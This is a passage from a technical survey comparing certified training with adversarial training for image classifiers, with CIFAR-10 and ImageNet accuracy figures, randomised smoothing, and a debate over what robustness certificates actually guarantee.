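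At the usual radius of 8/255, there is little evidence that certified losses improve robustness over good adversarial training. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy under attack of 36.11% for SABR and 36.02% for MTL-IBP, just above 35.93% for PGD training. But their PGD baseline used an l1 penalty on the weights, and N-FGSM alone reaches 37.76% on the same architecture with ordinary weight decay. In their benchmark, EDAC, an adversarial training method that takes an extra gradient step, reached 42.48%.

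### The distance between attacks and proofs

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are far larger than these. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger attack that researchers report. As of April 2026, its highest robust accuracy at radius 8/255 was 73.71%, for a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The highest certified accuracy at this radius among the results compared here is SortNet's 40.39%. De Palma calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned leaders at this radius and excludes it when judging progress on ReLU networks.

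Subtracting one record from the other gives 33 points, but much of that difference has nothing to do with proof:

| Network | Training | Clean | Robust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | Complete verifier |
| CNN-7 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | AutoAttack |
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 79.11% | 46.95% | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial training, synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

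On the same network, certified training gives 7 points less robust accuracy and 25 points less clean accuracy than the best adversarial training. The other 31 points of the gap in robust accuracy come with a larger network, more data and a better recipe. Certified training cannot simply adopt these changes. The IBP loss on an untrained PreActResNet-18 is 10¹⁶, which indicates how loose interval bounds become in a deeper network. Melis and colleagues still used CNN-7 and the standard training sets in 2026, so their results do not show how much synthetic data would help.

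Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but papers often omit an undefended network for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with undefended ones. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust classifiers were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture, and 12.0 points less accurate than the best undefended network overall. For CIFAR-100, the gaps were 17.5 and 29.5 points. About half of the architecture matches across all tracks are approximate, so the 7.6- and 17.5-point gaps are less certain.

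Without any defence, CNN-7 classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 8/255, training the same network with PGD lowers this accuracy by 12.6 points, and training it with MTL-IBP lowers it by 37.0. At 2/255, the drops are 2.6 and 12.5 points. Training for a certificate therefore reduces accuracy considerably at both radii, but at 2/255 the MTL-IBP network still classifies nearly four out of five images correctly.

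### ImageNet, transformers and language models

Adversarial training works at full ImageNet resolution and on transformers. The 30 ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's survey average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They lose 8.5 points of clean accuracy compared with undefended versions of the same architecture. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 61.42% accuracy under 50 PGD steps for one of the strongest, a large Swin Transformer with 78.92% clean accuracy. PGD overstates robustness somewhat. In the same tests, the leading CIFAR-10 network scored 76.36% under PGD, almost three points above its AutoAttack result.

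Among the gradient penalties, the gradient-norm loss of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues comes closest to this scale, with 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack on a Swin Transformer. The evidence for margin losses is more limited. Elsayed and colleagues trained on ImageNet but tested only with FGSM and its iterated version, and Xu and colleagues tested DyART under AutoAttack only on datasets up to the size of Tiny-ImageNet.

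Convex relaxations have been applied to ImageNet only with downscaled images. Gowal and colleagues trained on 64 × 64 images at a radius of 1/255 in 2018, and De Palma's CC-Dist still used that setting in 2026. Exp-IBP's best certified accuracy there was 13.30%.

Certificates for full-size ImageNet images usually come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and bounds how far the majority vote can shift. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and holds with high probability. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a certified accuracy of 45.0% at a Euclidean radius of 1.0 for smoothing combined with adversarial training. Smoothing scales much further than IBP, but its guarantee against maximum-norm attacks is small. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so a Euclidean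 radius of 1.0 guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only 1/√150,528, or about 0.7/255.

Attackers of language models change words or characters, and a box around pixel values does not describe such changes. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) mention certificates for sequence classifiers based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Abad Rocamora, Xu, Kaulen and Melis, each with colleagues, ran all their experiments on images, so their rankings of losses may not carry over to text.

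### What a certificate establishes

A certificate proves that the prediction stays the same everywhere in a stated region around a given input. Cullen and colleagues argue that users will take this to mean much more than it does, and that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main objection is that a certificate does not show that the prediction is right. For example, a classifier that always gives the same label is certified for every image at every radius.

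Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, because it counts only images whose certified prediction matches the known label. In deployment, the true label is unknown, and an attacked image can also receive a certificate. On the example network, an attacker allowed to move the input by 2.5 can take it from x = 0 to x = −2.5, where the score gap is −5.5. Every point within distance 1 of −2.5 also has a negative gap, so a verifier could issue a valid certificate of radius 1 for the wrong class.

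An attack can change a correct prediction and still earn a certificate only if it moves the input further than the certified radius. Wong and Kolter's detector relies on this. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is constant when the attacker's limit is known, but whether anyone can know that limit in practice is disputed.

A certificate's guarantee also depends on the norm used to measure changes. Cullen and colleagues prove a general rule for converting a certificate from one norm to another. By that rule, a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value covers Euclidean changes of length up to 8/255, or about 0.031, because a Euclidean attacker can put the whole change into one value. The standard Euclidean test on CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 0.5, about sixteen times as large. Small rotations and shifts usually fall outside both regions, and neither kind of certificate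 addresses attacks that corrupt the training data or copy the model.

Publishing certificates may help an attacker, because a certified radius identifies a region that contains no adversarial example and that a search can therefore skip. For this reason, Cullen and colleagues recommend that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates. They also want papers to report memory, run time and how well the computation can be parallelized, since users currently have little basis for choosing between methods. The annual verification competition VNN-COMP compares methods under controlled conditions, but only verifiers that propagate bounds.

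In response to the argument that partial protection is better than none, they accept that a certificate can improve security, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. This concern is about how certificates are described and deployed, not about their mathematics.

A stronger reply is that the alternative to certificates, evidence from attacks, has repeatedly proved unreliable. It failed for the seven defences that Athalye et al. defeated in 2018, for GAIRAT, and for the large-margin variants that Brooks et al. tested.

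AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by adding an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. It raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that approximates the gradient of the added operation then reduced this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. Similarly, RobustBench now lists the modified CIFAR-100 network at 42.25% instead of 44.78%, below the original network's 42.66%. Bunzel's survey of July 2026 still gives the uncorrected 75.28% for CIFAR-10.

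A stronger attack cannot lower a certified accuracy in this way if the verifier is correct, but its code can still contain errors. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, another field with mathematical guarantees, where researchers found attacks that exploit floating-point arithmetic. According to RobustBench's entry rules, certain kinds of defence often only obstruct gradient-based attacks, but the rules make an exception for those with concrete provable guarantees.

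Defences that add something unusual to the network or the loss have a much worse record of failure than plain adversarial training. The leading CIFAR-10 network has the same accuracy under AutoAttack as under the best known attack, and new attacks would have to lower that accuracy by another 33 percentage points to reach SortNet's certified accuracy.
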